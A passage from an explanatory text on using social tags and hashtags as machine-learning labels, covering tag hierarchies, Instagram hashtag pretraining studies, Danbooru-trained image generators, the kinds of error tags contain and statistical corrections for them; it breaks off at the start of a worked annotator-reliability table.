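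Researchers usually judge such trees by comparing them with hierarchies built by hand. Benz and colleagues used WordNet and Wikipedia's category system, and reported clear similarities. *Evaluation of Folksonomy Induction Algorithms* (Strohmaier, Helic and colleagues, 2012) made a broader comparison, with data from five tagging systems. The algorithms designed for tags did better than general-purpose hierarchical clustering methods. The paper also tested how useful the trees were for navigation, which a resemblance to WordNet does not guarantee.

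A common way to score a tree is to compare everything above and below each tag with what the reference has there, then average over the tags that the tree and the reference share. In the six-tag tree, *cheetah* has *animal* and *cat* above it and *kenya* below it. A reference would have only *animal* and *cat*. Two of the tree's three relations are correct, so precision for this tag is 67%. The tree includes both of the reference's relations, so recall is 100%. If the reference has no entry for Kenya, the scorer leaves that tag out and precision rises to 100%, although the tree hasn't changed.

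Correct relations between tags can also look like errors when checked against WordNet. Körner, Benz and colleagues found in *Stop Thinking, Start Tagging* that the closest tag to *doom* in part of their Delicious data was *quake*. Both are video games, so the match is good. But on a measure that combines the length of the WordNet path between two words with how specific their shared category is, they were about 18 units apart, farther than the average of 15.8 for randomly paired tags. The closest WordNet match for *doom* was *will*, which is unrelated to the game.

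This kind of comparison can show that one algorithm recovers more ordinary English word relations than another, and it can reveal a tree that is mostly nonsense. If a tree matched WordNet perfectly, though, a researcher could simply use WordNet, as Facebook's researchers did when they merged Instagram hashtags. A folksonomy is worth having for the new terms and community jargon it could add. The reference is least useful for checking those, so somebody has to look at a sample of the tree.

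### Who supplies the useful structure?

Körner and colleagues tested whether concepts are better extracted from the tags of "categorizers", who use a small, consistent set of tags like folders, or "describers", who attach many loosely chosen keywords. They ranked about 100,000 Delicious users, each with at least 100 bookmarks, by several measures of verbosity. Starting from either end of the ranking, they added users in steps, found each tag's closest match by cosine similarity, and measured how far apart the two tags were in WordNet.

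The describers did better than the categorizers. When Körner and colleagues ranked users by how many different tags they had per bookmarked page, the top 40% produced closer matches than the whole set of users. The matches kept improving until the researchers had included 70% of users, and then got worse. Categorizers did worse than the same number of users chosen at random.

This is partly because the method learns from pairs of tags in the same post, and a post with two tags contains one pair while a post with six contains 15. Someone who files every page under a single tag contributes nothing, however sensible the tag is. The 1% of users with the fewest tags per post yielded almost no matches to look up in WordNet. So the result is good evidence that verbose taggers are useful for this method, but not that their tags are more accurate. Körner and colleagues suggest that how people tag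 affects the quality of the structure, but they compared existing users and did not ask anyone to tag differently.

Taggers can also be too verbose. The study's best matches came from removing the 10% of users with the most tags per post. Many of these users were spammers, who typically used more than nine tags per post.

A small share of users can produce much of a folksonomy. Lorince and colleagues defined "supertaggers" as the most active taggers who together account for half of all tag assignments. They made up 4.25% of taggers on Delicious, 2.55% on Flickr and 0.97% on the music site Last.fm. Only 28% of the Last.fm users in the data had ever tagged anything, so about one user in 370 supplied half of the site's tags. The influence of such a small group on the list of classes is easier to measure than its bias, meaning how far its judgement differs from everyone else's.

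Supertaggers and other users ranked the most popular tags in much the same order, and their agreement was highest for the top 57 tags on Delicious, 224 on Last.fm and 333 on Flickr. These tags accounted for 54% of all tag assignments on Last.fm and around 30% on Delicious and Flickr. The share may be higher on Last.fm because music has a well-known set of genres. Beyond these top tags, the two groups increasingly used different words. Supertaggers on Last.fm were also more likely to tag obscure music, so the labels for less popular songs depend more heavily on them.

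Even the core is not ready to use as a list of classes. Eight of Flickr's ten most popular tags were the same for both groups, and those eight included *2004*, *2005*, *family* and *friends*, which a model can hardly learn from a photo's pixels.

### Communities that tidy up their tags

Some communities group tags into concepts by hand instead of with algorithms. Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, lets authors tag their stories however they like. Volunteers called tag wranglers then connect different wordings of the same idea to one standard tag, which they can place under a broader one. A reader who filters by the standard tag finds stories with any of the connected wordings, but each story still displays the words its author chose. Wranglers can leave tags unconnected if they are jokes or comments to the reader.

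Members of Danbooru, an image board for anime-style art, share responsibility for tagging each image and can correct one another's tags. They also maintain two kinds of rules for changing tags. An alias replaces one tag with another, so that variants become the same tag. An implication adds a broader tag whenever someone uses a narrower one, so an image tagged *cat ears* is also tagged *animal ears*.

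Implications are especially valuable for training because they fill in some of the true tags that people leave out. They also spread mistakes. If someone tagged a greyhound *cheetah*, the implication would add a false *cat* tag as well.

Both communities rely on people who know the subject. A wrangler knows whether two names belong to the same character or to two characters who appear in the same stories, a distinction the cosine doesn't capture. This work needs a continuing supply of volunteers because new fandoms and new words arrive all the time. Archive of Our Own keeps the author's wording, so a later researcher who disagrees with a merger can go back to it. Danbooru's current tags are cleaner, but after an alias has taken effect they no longer show which word a person typed.

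### Should anyone merge the words at all?

The best-known case for leaving tags alone is Clay Shirky's essay *Ontology Is Overrated* (2005). Shirky argued that library classifications inherited a constraint from shelves, where a book can be in only one place, and that links and tags remove it. Cataloguers also have to guess how readers will think and which categories will last, and a category named after a country stops making sense when the country breaks up. Shirky objected to merging tags because apparent synonyms often differ in meaning. People who say "movies" and people who say "cinema" tend to have different films in mind, so combining the words loses information.

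Librarians' first argument for a controlled vocabulary is that it helps people search. A controlled vocabulary is an agreed list of terms in which each concept has one preferred name, with cross-references from the alternatives. Someone who looks up "movies" is directed to the same heading as someone who looks up "cinema", and finds everything under it. With free tags, searchers have to think of every word that other people might have used, and cannot tell what they have missed. The cross-references also answer part of Shirky's objection, since people can still search the catalogue using the alternative words.

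They don't answer Shirky's point about cost. He accepted that formal classification works well for a small, stable collection with expert cataloguers and users who know the system, but he thought the web had none of these features. Archive of Our Own suggests that free tagging and formal classification are more compatible than either side implied, because its writers tag freely and its volunteers control only the connections between tags. But it has a committed community with a shared subject, which a general photo site lacks.

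Whether to merge two tags into one training label depends on whether the model's input reflects the difference between them. A model given only a film poster has little to gain from separate classes for *movies* and *cinema*, but a recommender system that is also given the identity of each tagger might learn something about their taste from the word they chose. Different models can therefore need different lists of classes from the same folksonomy, which is a good reason to record any merger in a separate table and leave the original tags unchanged.

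## How well do models trained on tags perform?

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much the choice of classes matters by making three lists of hashtags for the same pool of Instagram photos. The shortest had about 1,500 hashtags, chosen to match the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard image recognition test. The longest had about 17,000 hashtags that match nouns in WordNet, and the middle list kept the roughly 8,500 most common of those.

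Mahajan and colleagues wanted to find out whether hashtags could replace some hand-made labels. In 2018, researchers usually trained an image model on ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million hand-labelled photos (pretraining), then adjusted it on a smaller data set for their task (fine-tuning). Mahajan and colleagues instead pretrained on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos, and fine-tuned on hand-labelled data as usual.

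### From hashtags to a training set

Hashtags contain no spaces, so the researchers looked each one up in WordNet both as typed and with a space inserted at each possible position in turn, which is how *brownbear* matches "brown bear". They merged two hashtags only if they matched exactly the same set of meanings. This rule is much stricter than the cosine cutoff that put guitars and drums in one group on Delicious. But it doesn't separate the different meanings of an ambiguous word, so photos of a bird and of a building site can both end up under #crane.

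A billion photos labeled from the long list had about two hashtags each on average. Under the equal-shares rule, a photo tagged #cat and #sofa has a target of ½ for each. The model's probabilities across the list must add up to 1. If it gives #cat 0.4 and #sofa 0.1, the cross-entropy is −½ ln 0.4 − ½ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.61. Giving each 0.25 lowers this to 1.39, and the minimum of 0.69 requires 0.5 for each. Because nobody typed #lamp, its target is 0, and any probability the model gives it keeps the cross-entropy above the minimum, even if the photo shows a lamp.

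Some hashtags are also vastly more common than others. On the long list, #fineart appeared more than a million times as often as #shirtfront. If a model trains on photos in their natural proportions, it spends most of its time on a few popular words. Mahajan and colleagues therefore repeated photos with rarer hashtags. If *f*(*h*) is the number of photos with hashtag *h* and *t* is a chosen threshold, the number of copies is

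$$r(h) = \max\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{t}{f(h)}}\right)$$

For a photo with several hashtags, the rarest one determines the number of copies. If *t* is one million, a photo whose hashtag appears on 10,000 photos gets 10 copies, and one whose hashtag appears on 100 photos gets 100 copies. This reduces the ratio between the two hashtags' frequencies from 100 to 10. Resampling raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 6 percentage points. A stronger version without the square root, which makes hashtags roughly equally frequent, worked about as well.

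### What hashtag pretraining achieved

The researchers fine-tuned the model by replacing the layer that predicts hashtags with one for the target classes, then continuing training on hand-labelled photos. The table gives the share of ImageNet-1k test photos for which the model's top guess matched the label.

| Pretraining data | Size of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet-1k only) | standard | 79.6% |
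| 940 million photos, 1,500 hashtags | standard | 84.2% |
| 3.5 billion photos, 17,000 hashtags | standard | 84.2% |
| 940 million photos, 1,500 hashtags | about four times larger | 85.4% |

The best earlier result that Mahajan and colleagues list was 82.7%. Larger models improved accuracy only with Instagram pretraining, and accuracy stayed at around 79.6% when they were trained on ImageNet alone. When the researchers froze the hashtag-trained model and trained only a simple classifier on top, accuracy reached 83.6%, so the model had already learned most of what it needed from the hashtags and fine-tuning added little.

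Mahajan and colleagues checked whether test photos had also appeared in the model's training data. They found copies of 150 of the 50,000 test photos on Instagram, and counting all of these as wrong would lower the model's accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.9%. When people rechecked the apparent errors, accuracy rose to 90.4% for the model pretrained on 3.5 billion photos and to 87.5% for the one trained on ImageNet alone. This cut the pretrained model's lead from 4.6 points to 2.9, so part of its gain on the official test seems to have come from matching ImageNet's choice of label more often. The remaining lead is substantial, but outsiders could not repeat the study because they couldn't download the same photos in bulk.

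The two middle rows of the table show the effect of the list of classes. With a short list that matched the test, the model needed only about a quarter as many photos to reach the same score as with the long list. The short list lost this advantage on broader tests. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, models pretrained with the long list scored about 7 points higher. For telling bird species apart, the short list was better when photos were limited, but the long list overtook it at around 100 million photos.

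Each tenfold increase in the number of photos added roughly the same number of points, although the gains began to shrink between one billion and 3.5 billion. The model still performed well when the researchers replaced some hashtags with random ones.

Tasks that depend on an object's position benefited less. Hashtag pretraining raised the main detection score from 43.7% to 45.2% on COCO, a data set for finding and outlining objects. The improvement was much larger on a measure that accepts loosely placed boxes, so the model was probably better at naming objects than at locating them. Hashtag pretraining was worse than ImageNet pretraining for finding particular points on an object, such as a person's joints (65.3% against 67.0%). ImageNet's labels don't record positions either, so the lack of that information can't explain the difference by itself. Perhaps ImageNet pretraining helps more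 because its photos usually show the labelled object prominently, whereas a hashtag may refer to something in the corner or to the whole scene.

### The 2022 follow-up

Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) returned to the method in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, using 3.6 billion Instagram photos and newer kinds of model. "Weakly supervised" means trained on noisy labels from a source such as hashtags instead of from annotators. The project was called SWAG.

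The new list grouped about 75,000 hashtags into 27,000 labels, so #eggplant and #aubergine became one label. It kept only words that WordNet files under animals, artefacts, food, objects, plants or events, which excluded #newyork. The researchers also repeated photos with rare hashtags, those on fewer than 5,000 photos, about 100 times, until these made up 30% of the training examples. In a trial with 100 million photos, this repetition raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 76.6%, and the longer list raised it to 77.0%. Increasing the share of rare hashtags to 70% lost most of the gain.

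After fine-tuning, the best SWAG model scored 88.6% on ImageNet-1k, about three points more than the best model of 2018. It was a vision transformer, a newer design, and it used higher-resolution images, so not all of the improvement came from the hashtags.

A model of the same design and size also scored 88.6% after supervised pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. Singh and colleagues thought that their 3.6 billion photos provided about as much useful information as Google's 300 million, so one JFT image would be about as informative as 12 hashtagged photos. The comparison is of limited use because little is known about how Google labelled its images. Mahajan and colleagues quote a description of an algorithm that combined web signals, links between pages and user feedback. Singh and colleagues counted the data as supervised because there were signs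 of manual curation, but the labels may partly be another kind of crowd label.

ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million hand-labelled images, is a better guide to the value of careful labelling. The smallest transformer in the SWAG study scored 85.3% on ImageNet-1k after pretraining on hashtags and 84.2% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 250 times fewer photos. On iNaturalist, a test with thousands of plant and animal species, the scores were almost the same, at 79.9% and 79.8%. A larger transformer gained nearly three points on ImageNet-1k from hashtag pretraining, but it also used larger images. The quantity of hashtagged photos made up for the low quality of their labels, which is worthwhile if the photos are free and computing power is plentiful.

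Self-supervised learning uses no labels. For example, a model may learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photo. Singh and colleagues compared SWAG with SEER, a self-supervised model of the same design trained on a similar collection of Instagram photos without the hashtags. They fine-tuned both models on different amounts of ImageNet-1k.

| Share of ImageNet-1k labels used | Photos per class | Without hashtags (SEER) | With hashtags (SWAG) |
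|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 13 | 57.5% | 79.2% |
| 10% | about 130 | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| 100% | about 1,300 | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Hashtags were most valuable when hand-made labels were scarce. SWAG was trained on more than three times as many photos, including more photos of rare subjects, so the hashtags were not the only difference. Still, a gap of nearly 22 points is hard to explain without them. Singh and colleagues warned that larger self-supervised models might change the result.

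### Learning features or supplying answers

All the accuracies above come from models that researchers tuned and tested on hand-labelled data. Training on hashtags taught the models general features, such as shapes and textures that tend to go with fur or wheels. The researchers then discarded the layer that had learned which hashtags people use, which removed many of the taggers' habits. A model can learn a good deal about cats from photos in which only some of the cats are tagged, as long as it is later trained on hand-labelled examples that show exactly when to answer "cat".

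Singh and colleagues also tested the hashtag layer directly, using WordNet to match hashtags with ImageNet-1k's classes and doing no fine-tuning (zero-shot transfer). A model that scored 87.9% after fine-tuning scored 65.1% this way. One reason is that the model had learned how common each hashtag was, so it tended to predict popular hashtags when a photo was unclear, while ImageNet-1k's test set has equally many photos of every class. Adjusting the outputs so that all classes were predicted about equally often raised accuracy to 75.3%. The adjustment did not use the correct labels, but it did require the whole batch of test photos and the knowledge that the classes were balanced, both of which are usually unavailable when photos are labeled as they arrive.

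Some of the remaining gap of more than 12 points arises because hashtags and ImageNet classes categorize images differently, and fine-tuning teaches the model ImageNet's conventions. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many hashtags are wrong. In practice, its cause matters less than the fact that a set of carefully labelled examples closed it. Meta released the pretrained models without the hashtag layer, partly because of tests for harmful associations.

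Tags are least reliable as test labels. Mahajan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between how well their model predicted a hashtag and how concrete the word was rated, so the model tended to do better on words like #eiffeltower than on words like #party. A low score for #party might mean that the model is bad at recognising parties, or that people use the word for photos with little in common, and someone has to look at the photos to tell which. If the training and test labels come from the same taggers, a model can also raise its score by learning the taggers' mistakes.

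### Classifying web pages by their bookmarks

Tags can also serve as input to a classifier whose training labels come from another source. Zubiaga, Martínez and Fresno tested this in *Augmenting Web Page Classifiers with Social Annotations*, using 12,616 web pages popular on Delicious. The labels were 17 broad categories from the Open Directory Project, a web catalogue whose volunteer editors had already assigned each page to one category by hand. The classifier was a support vector machine, which here scores each category by a weighted sum of a page's words or tags and picks the highest.

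The researchers compared several ways of giving the classifier the tags. The table below shows how often it chose the editors' category after training on 6,000 pages. The right-hand column is for a harder version of the task with narrower categories.

| Information about the page | 17 categories | 243 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the page | 61.0% | 47.0% |
| Users' notes and reviews | 64.6% | 52.4% |
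| Top ten tags, with the share of users who chose each | 47.6% | 33.0% |
| All tags, without counts | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Top ten tags, with counts | 65.2% | 53.6% |
| All tags, with counts | 66.5% | 54.7% |

Tags with counts outperformed the text of the page in both versions, by 5.5 and 7.7 points. Adding the rarer tags to the top ten also helped a little. But on the broad categories, tags without counts, the only kind that sites like Flickr store, did worse than the text.

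The poor result for shares is surprising, because a share contains nearly the same information as a count. It may be partly due to the classifier's settings, which Zubiaga and colleagues left at their defaults. A support vector machine can behave very differently when its inputs are fractions between 0 and 1 instead of counts that run into the thousands. The ranking of tags above text would be more convincing if they had tuned the classifier separately for each kind of input.

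The sample also favours tags. Every page in it had been bookmarked by at least 100 people, which most web pages never are. With only 600 pages for training, tags beat page text by less than one point on the 17 categories. So the study shows that many people's tags can describe a popular page better than its own text does, once editors have labelled a few thousand pages for training.

Zubiaga, Fresno and colleagues (2013), in *Harnessing Folksonomies to Produce a Social Classification of Resources*, extended the work to 24,861 books, using tags from LibraryThing and GoodReads and the subject classes of the Library of Congress. Books are a promising case because a classifier often has no access to the full text and cataloguing is expensive, at an average of $94.58 per record by the Library of Congress's 2002 estimate. Zubiaga and colleagues found that how well a given way of representing tags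 worked depended greatly on whether the site suggested tags to its users. Delicious suggested other people's tags, GoodReads suggested users' own earlier tags, and LibraryThing suggested none. A tag count of 50 may therefore mean something different on each site, so a method that works on one needs to be tested again on another.

### From hashtags to captions

By the time of the SWAG study, general image models could also get free supervision from the text that accompanies pictures on the web. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and Google's ALIGN did the same with a billion. Without fine-tuning, they scored 76.2% and 76.4% on ImageNet-1k, slightly more than SWAG's 75.3%, and CLIP used about a ninth as many images as SWAG. Singh and colleagues pointed out that CLIP's data looked more carefully selected and that the systems also differed in other ways, so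 the scores don't prove that captions are better labels than tags.

Captions have practical advantages over tags. A model that matches images with text can compare a photo with any written description, while a model that predicts hashtags can only choose from its list. A caption can also state that a dog is chasing a cat, which the separate tags *dog* and *cat* cannot.

Meta's vision models from 2025 no longer rely on predicting hashtags. Meta CLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learn from images paired with text, and DINOv3 learns from unlabeled images. The SWAG results show that models could learn good features from billions of hashtags, and that this worked better than the self-supervised methods available in 2022, but they don't show how hashtag training would compare with DINOv3.

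### Image generators that learn from Danbooru

Developers of anime-style image generators still use community tags directly as training labels. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator made by further training Stable Diffusion XL, a general image model, on pictures from the image board Danbooru. The paper lists six similar models by other developers, all of which take tags as prompts. The data set sizes it gives range from 2.1 million to 8.4 million images.

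A classifier predicts tags from a picture, while a generator produces a picture from tags. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise using the picture's tags. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the tags in the user's prompt. Mahajan and colleagues replaced their classifier's hashtag layer after training, but a generator keeps its tag vocabulary, so it reproduces any odd ways people on Danbooru use a tag.

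One advantage of training on Danbooru's tags is that many users know them and want exactly what the tags mean there. The first version of Illustrious was trained on 7.5 million images with their original tags, and Park and colleagues report several problems with it. The model confused two meanings of *doctor*, which is both a profession and the name of a character. Some images with several characters had very few tags, so much of what they showed was unlabeled. The model also failed at requests like "covering wound with left hand", because tags for such specific actions are too rare.

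One fix by Park and colleagues shows how missing tags affect an image generator. Developers often hide some of a picture's tags at random during training, so that the model also learns to work with short prompts. When Park and colleagues hid tags for sexual content, the model occasionally produced such images when users hadn't asked for them. It had been trained on explicit pictures with only harmless tags attached, and had learned to associate the two. They then stopped hiding these tags, which let users exclude the content by excluding the tags. This fix can't help when an uploader forgot the tag, which would have the same effect as hiding it.

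Votes also enter the training data through quality tags, which Park and colleagues derived from the scores Danbooru users give images. The tags range from *worst quality* for roughly the lowest 8% to *masterpiece* for roughly the highest 8%, and people add *masterpiece* to a prompt to get a better picture. Typical scores changed over time and varied with how explicit an image was rated, so the developers ranked each image within a moving window instead of using a fixed cutoff. This is fairer to older images, but the tags still reflect an image's popularity on Danbooru rather than how well it was drawn.

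The quality of the resulting models is harder to judge than it was for Instagram. Park and colleagues asked people to choose between images from different generators and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. They also used a program to measure whether two pictures show the same character. They report that Illustrious outperformed other widely used models, but they developed Illustrious and ran the tests themselves. The competing models also differed in training data, image size and length of training, so the ratings do not show how much the tags contributed.

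### Tags as raw material for captions

Later versions of Illustrious combined tags with sentences in ordinary language, and the data set grew to 20 million images. Park and colleagues concluded that tags alone make it difficult to control where several characters stand and what each is doing. For instance, the tags *1girl*, *1boy*, *red hair* and *hat* don't specify who is wearing the hat.

Other developers now use tags to help a model write the captions. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes instructions for a captioning model that receives both a picture and its tags from an image board. The model must treat the tags as anchors and work them into natural prose. In principle, this combines the community's knowledge of characters and costumes with the model's ability to describe a scene, but a wrong tag may be harder to spot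 in a confident sentence than on its own.

Danbooru's records are still used as a source of data. *AnimeAdapter* (2026), a system that keeps a character's appearance consistent between images, started with about 9.1 million of them. It kept about 4.5 million after removing sexual content, identified by the site's own ratings, and posts with more than one main subject.

Some newer projects avoid community tags. *oboro* (2025) trained its image generator on pictures with verified rights, so that animation companies could use it without legal worries, and a program wrote the captions. Its quality tags came from another program's scores for attractiveness, whereas Illustrious based them on votes. *AniMatrix* (2026), an anime video model, uses tags from a fixed taxonomy. They are assigned by a captioning program whose training data included 500,000 clips with captions corrected by people.

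Even where developers no longer train on raw tags, users still type them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) used a hierarchy of 35,559 Danbooru tags to map the training text of models shared on the website CivitAI. The instructions for *Lens* (2026), a general image generator, require a program to rewrite prompts made of comma-separated tags as ordinary sentences. The program must preserve details such as *1girl*, *solo* and *from behind*, and must not guess that a generic list refers to a particular copyrighted character.

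## What kinds of error do tags contain, and can training correct them?

For training purposes, a tag is wrong if careful judges would have labelled the item differently. Taggers cause such errors in at least four ways. The first is omission, as when a photographer tags a street scene *paris* but doesn't tag the parked cars, because anyone can see them. The second is irrelevance, as when someone shares another person's photo with the hashtag *#repost*, which describes how the photo got there and not what it shows. The third is self-expression, as when a guitarist and a climber both type *#rock*, each in the sense that matters to them. The fourth is a plain mistake, such as tagging a photo of a cheetah *leopard*.

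Irrelevant tags are the easiest to deal with, because a researcher can delete the common ones from the list of labels. Veit, Nickel and colleagues (2017), in *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision*, removed the ten most frequent hashtags, including #instagram, #square and #canon, from a collection of about 99 million Flickr photos. The other three errors involve words that a model should learn, so deleting those words doesn't help.

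### What people leave out

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) examines the difference between what a picture contains and what people mention. For example, people call a Vespa yellow but don't mention the color of a bunch of yellow bananas, since most bananas are yellow.

This reporting bias has been measured on COCO, where each photo has five captions and a separate record of the objects in it. Of the 73 kinds of object compared, caption writers mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Taggers can leave out far more than caption writers do, because taggers often aren't trying to describe the photo.

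In *The Effects of Noisy Labels on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017) checked music tags by listening to the clips. They used 242,842 clips from the Million Song Dataset, whose tags come from Last.fm, and chose four tags that a listener can verify fairly objectively. For each tag, they listened to 50 clips with it and 50 without it.

| Tag | Wrong when present | True when absent | Clips with the tag | Clips that should have it (estimate) |
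|---|---|---|---|---|
| instrumental | 6% | 12% | 3.5% | 14.9% |
| female vocalists | 4% | 24% | 7.3% | 29.3% |
| male vocalists | 2% | 64% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| guitar | 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 70.4% |

On average, a tag's presence was wrong 3.5% of the time and its absence 42.5% of the time. Each percentage is based on only 50 clips, so the 70% for *guitar* could easily be 13 points too high or too low. But when Choi and colleagues listened to another 400 clips, they heard a guitar in 66.5% of them, close to the estimate in the last column.

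That estimate combines the two error rates. Of the 3,311 clips tagged *guitar*, 98% contain a guitar, and so do 70% of the other 239,531, for a total of about 170,900. Only about 3,245 of these, or 1.9%, have the tag. Choi and colleagues also report that 58.3% of the guitar clips in their first sample had the tag, but they deliberately made half of that sample tagged clips. By the same calculation, the matching tag appears on about 24% of clips with female vocalists, 22% of instrumentals and 1.9% of clips with male vocalists.

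People evidently tag what they find unusual or informative. Most pop songs have a bass guitar, for example, yet 237 other tags are more popular than the one for it. Some apparent errors arise because listeners tag whole songs, while researchers often have only a short preview. If the guitar comes in after the preview ends, the tag is correct for the song but wrong for the preview.

Omissions on this scale change what a model learns. Most of the clips without a *guitar* tag contain a guitar, so training pushes the model to distinguish guitars that people mention from those they don't. Choi and colleagues measured how often their model ranked a clip with a guitar above a clip without one. Judged by their own careful labels, it did so less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

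They also asked whether noisy tags can be used to tell which of several models is best. When the models differed widely in quality, scores based on the tags correlated strongly with scores based on careful labels (0.91 and 0.83). Among models of similar quality, the correlation was only 0.54. Tags can therefore help identify a much better music model, but they are a poor guide to small improvements.

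### The tagger's habits

Veit and colleagues measured how much hashtags depend on the person who types them. After removing users who averaged more than 15 hashtags per photo, they had 55.6 million photos from 315,745 people. They trained models on each person's earlier photos and tested whether the top prediction for a later photo was one of its actual hashtags.

The best model that used only the photo was right 29.2% of the time. Guesses based only on how often the photo's owner had used each hashtag before were right 38.1% of the time. A model that used both the photo and the owner's identity reached 43.7%.

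These figures are not error rates, because somebody who lives in London and always types #london is usually right, and people may upload dozens of photos from one trip with the same hashtags. But the figures support Vander Wal's view that the tagger's identity is essential to what a tag means. For someone who often tagged places in New York, the combined model changed its guess for a photo from #nature to #central park. The benefit was largest for people with more than about 27 photos, because the model needs examples of somebody's habits to adjust for them.

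Knowing the user helps a site suggest hashtags, because it helps predict what that user will type. For a general image classifier, the user's habits should be separated out, which requires a record of who typed each tag.

### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose there are ten kinds of animal and half of all labels change at random to one of the other nine. Photos of cheetahs then carry the label *cheetah* 50% of the time and each wrong label about 5.6% of the time. A model that learns approximately these frequencies will still give *cheetah* the highest probability. With *K* classes, the right label remains the most common as long as the share of changed labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% in this example.

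The same is true with two classes, as long as fewer than half of the labels change. If *p* is the chance that a photo shows a cheetah and *δ* is the chance that its label flips, the chance that its label is *cheetah* is

$$\tilde p = \delta + (1-2\delta)\,p$$

This is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the boundary between the classes doesn't move. But with random flips at *δ* = 0.2, even an unmistakable cheetah gets a probability of only 0.8. The difference between the classes shrinks to 60% of its former size, so the model needs roughly 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many photos to detect it equally well.

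Errors that depend on the photo are more harmful than random ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cheetah photos, 800 are close-ups and 200 are taken from far away. Taggers type *leopard* for 5% of the close-ups and 60% of the distant shots, which makes 160 mistakes. If those mistakes were scattered at random, most photos in both groups would still be tagged *cheetah*. Instead, most of the distant shots are tagged *leopard*, so the model learns to label distant cheetahs as leopards. Training on more photos with the same pattern of errors would only make the model more confident in that mistake.

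### Adding noise to a billion photos

Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of extra label noise using one billion Instagram photos and 17,000 hashtags. They replaced some hashtags with others drawn at random in proportion to their popularity, then pretrained a new model on the result. They trained only a simple classifier on top of this model with ImageNet's hand-made labels, because adjusting the whole model might have hidden the damage from the noise.

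Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that label noise may be a limited problem when a model trains on billions of images.

That conclusion is sound for random noise but doesn't extend to the errors people make. The replacements didn't depend on what a photo showed, so they could not give distant cheetahs one consistent wrong label. The experiment also didn't imitate reporting bias, in which people repeatedly leave out the same obvious things.

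The labels were already noisy before the experiment added more noise. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the existing noise is difficult to characterise, and *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) lists its level as unknown. The experiment therefore measured the harm from adding noise to an unknown amount, which may be much less than the harm from the noise already there. Emam and colleagues argue that human annotation remains indispensable, though most of Emam's co-authors worked at Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling. They also estimate that about 20% of the labels in JFT-300M, the private Google collection, are wrong, so SWAG's hashtags matched a collection that itself contained many errors.

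### Correcting for missing tags

If people tag a concept only some of the time, a model trained on the tags will underestimate how often it is present. A correction that Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008 assumes that nobody applies the tag wrongly and that people tag every true case with the same probability *c*. For a photo *x*,

$$P(\text{tag} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{true} \mid x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{true} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{tag} \mid x)}{c}$$

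If people tag cats in 20% of the photos that contain one, and the model predicts a 0.12 chance that a photo has the tag *cat*, the chance that the photo contains a cat is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

A researcher can estimate *c* by carefully labelling a sample and calculating the share of true cases that carry the tag. Another way is to average the model's predictions over tagged photos held out of training. All of those photos contain a cat, so the average should be close to *c*, provided the cat is unmistakable in each one.

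The correction fails when the chance of a tag depends on the item. Suppose people type *guitar* for half of the songs with a guitar solo but only 5% of the songs with background strumming, which are twice as common. The average tagging rate is then 20%, and the correction divides each predicted tag probability by it. A song with unmistakable strumming has a predicted tag probability of 0.05, which becomes a 25% chance of a guitar. A song with a solo has 0.5, which becomes 2.5. The 2.5 is clearly an error because a probability can't exceed 1, but the 25% is also wrong and is harder to notice.

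The correction divides every prediction by *c*, so it also magnifies small errors when *c* is low. For guitars on Last.fm, *c* is 1.9%, and predictions of 1.0% and 1.5% become 53% and 79%. Dividing every prediction by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the correction could not have fixed the music model's ranking, which placed clips with guitars below clips without them.

Misra and colleagues dropped the assumption that *c* is constant. Their model estimates both whether something is in a picture and whether people would mention it in that particular picture, then combines the two to predict the words people used. They scored how well it ranked pictures for 1,000 caption words, with 100 as a perfect score. The full version scored 36.3, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary model and 34.3 for a version with the same omission rate for every picture, which is good evidence that omission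 depends on the picture.

The model was also better at finding objects, whether or not anyone had mentioned them. For the 73 kinds with complete labels, its score rose from 63.7 to 66.8, while a model trained on the complete labels scored 76.3. The correction recovered about a quarter of the score lost to the omissions. On Flickr tags it roughly doubled the score, from 5.7 to 11.2, but those tests used the tags as the right answers, so they show that the model became better at predicting what people tag, not at detecting what they leave out.

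The chance that an object is present and the chance that people mention it when it is cannot be determined separately from tags alone. A probability of 0.12 for the tag "cat" could mean a 60% chance that a cat is present and a 20% chance that people mention it if so, or a 24% chance that it is present and a 50% chance that they mention it. Misra and colleagues initially treated the words as accurate and let the model adjust the omission rates only later in training. A different starting point might have led the model to different estimates of the two.

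### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating both the true labels and each person's reliability when several people answer the same question. It starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority's answers, and measures how often each person agrees with that guess. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable people more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

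Suppose five people say whether each of ten photos shows a cheetah or a leopard. The table shows how each person labeled each photo.

| Photos | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
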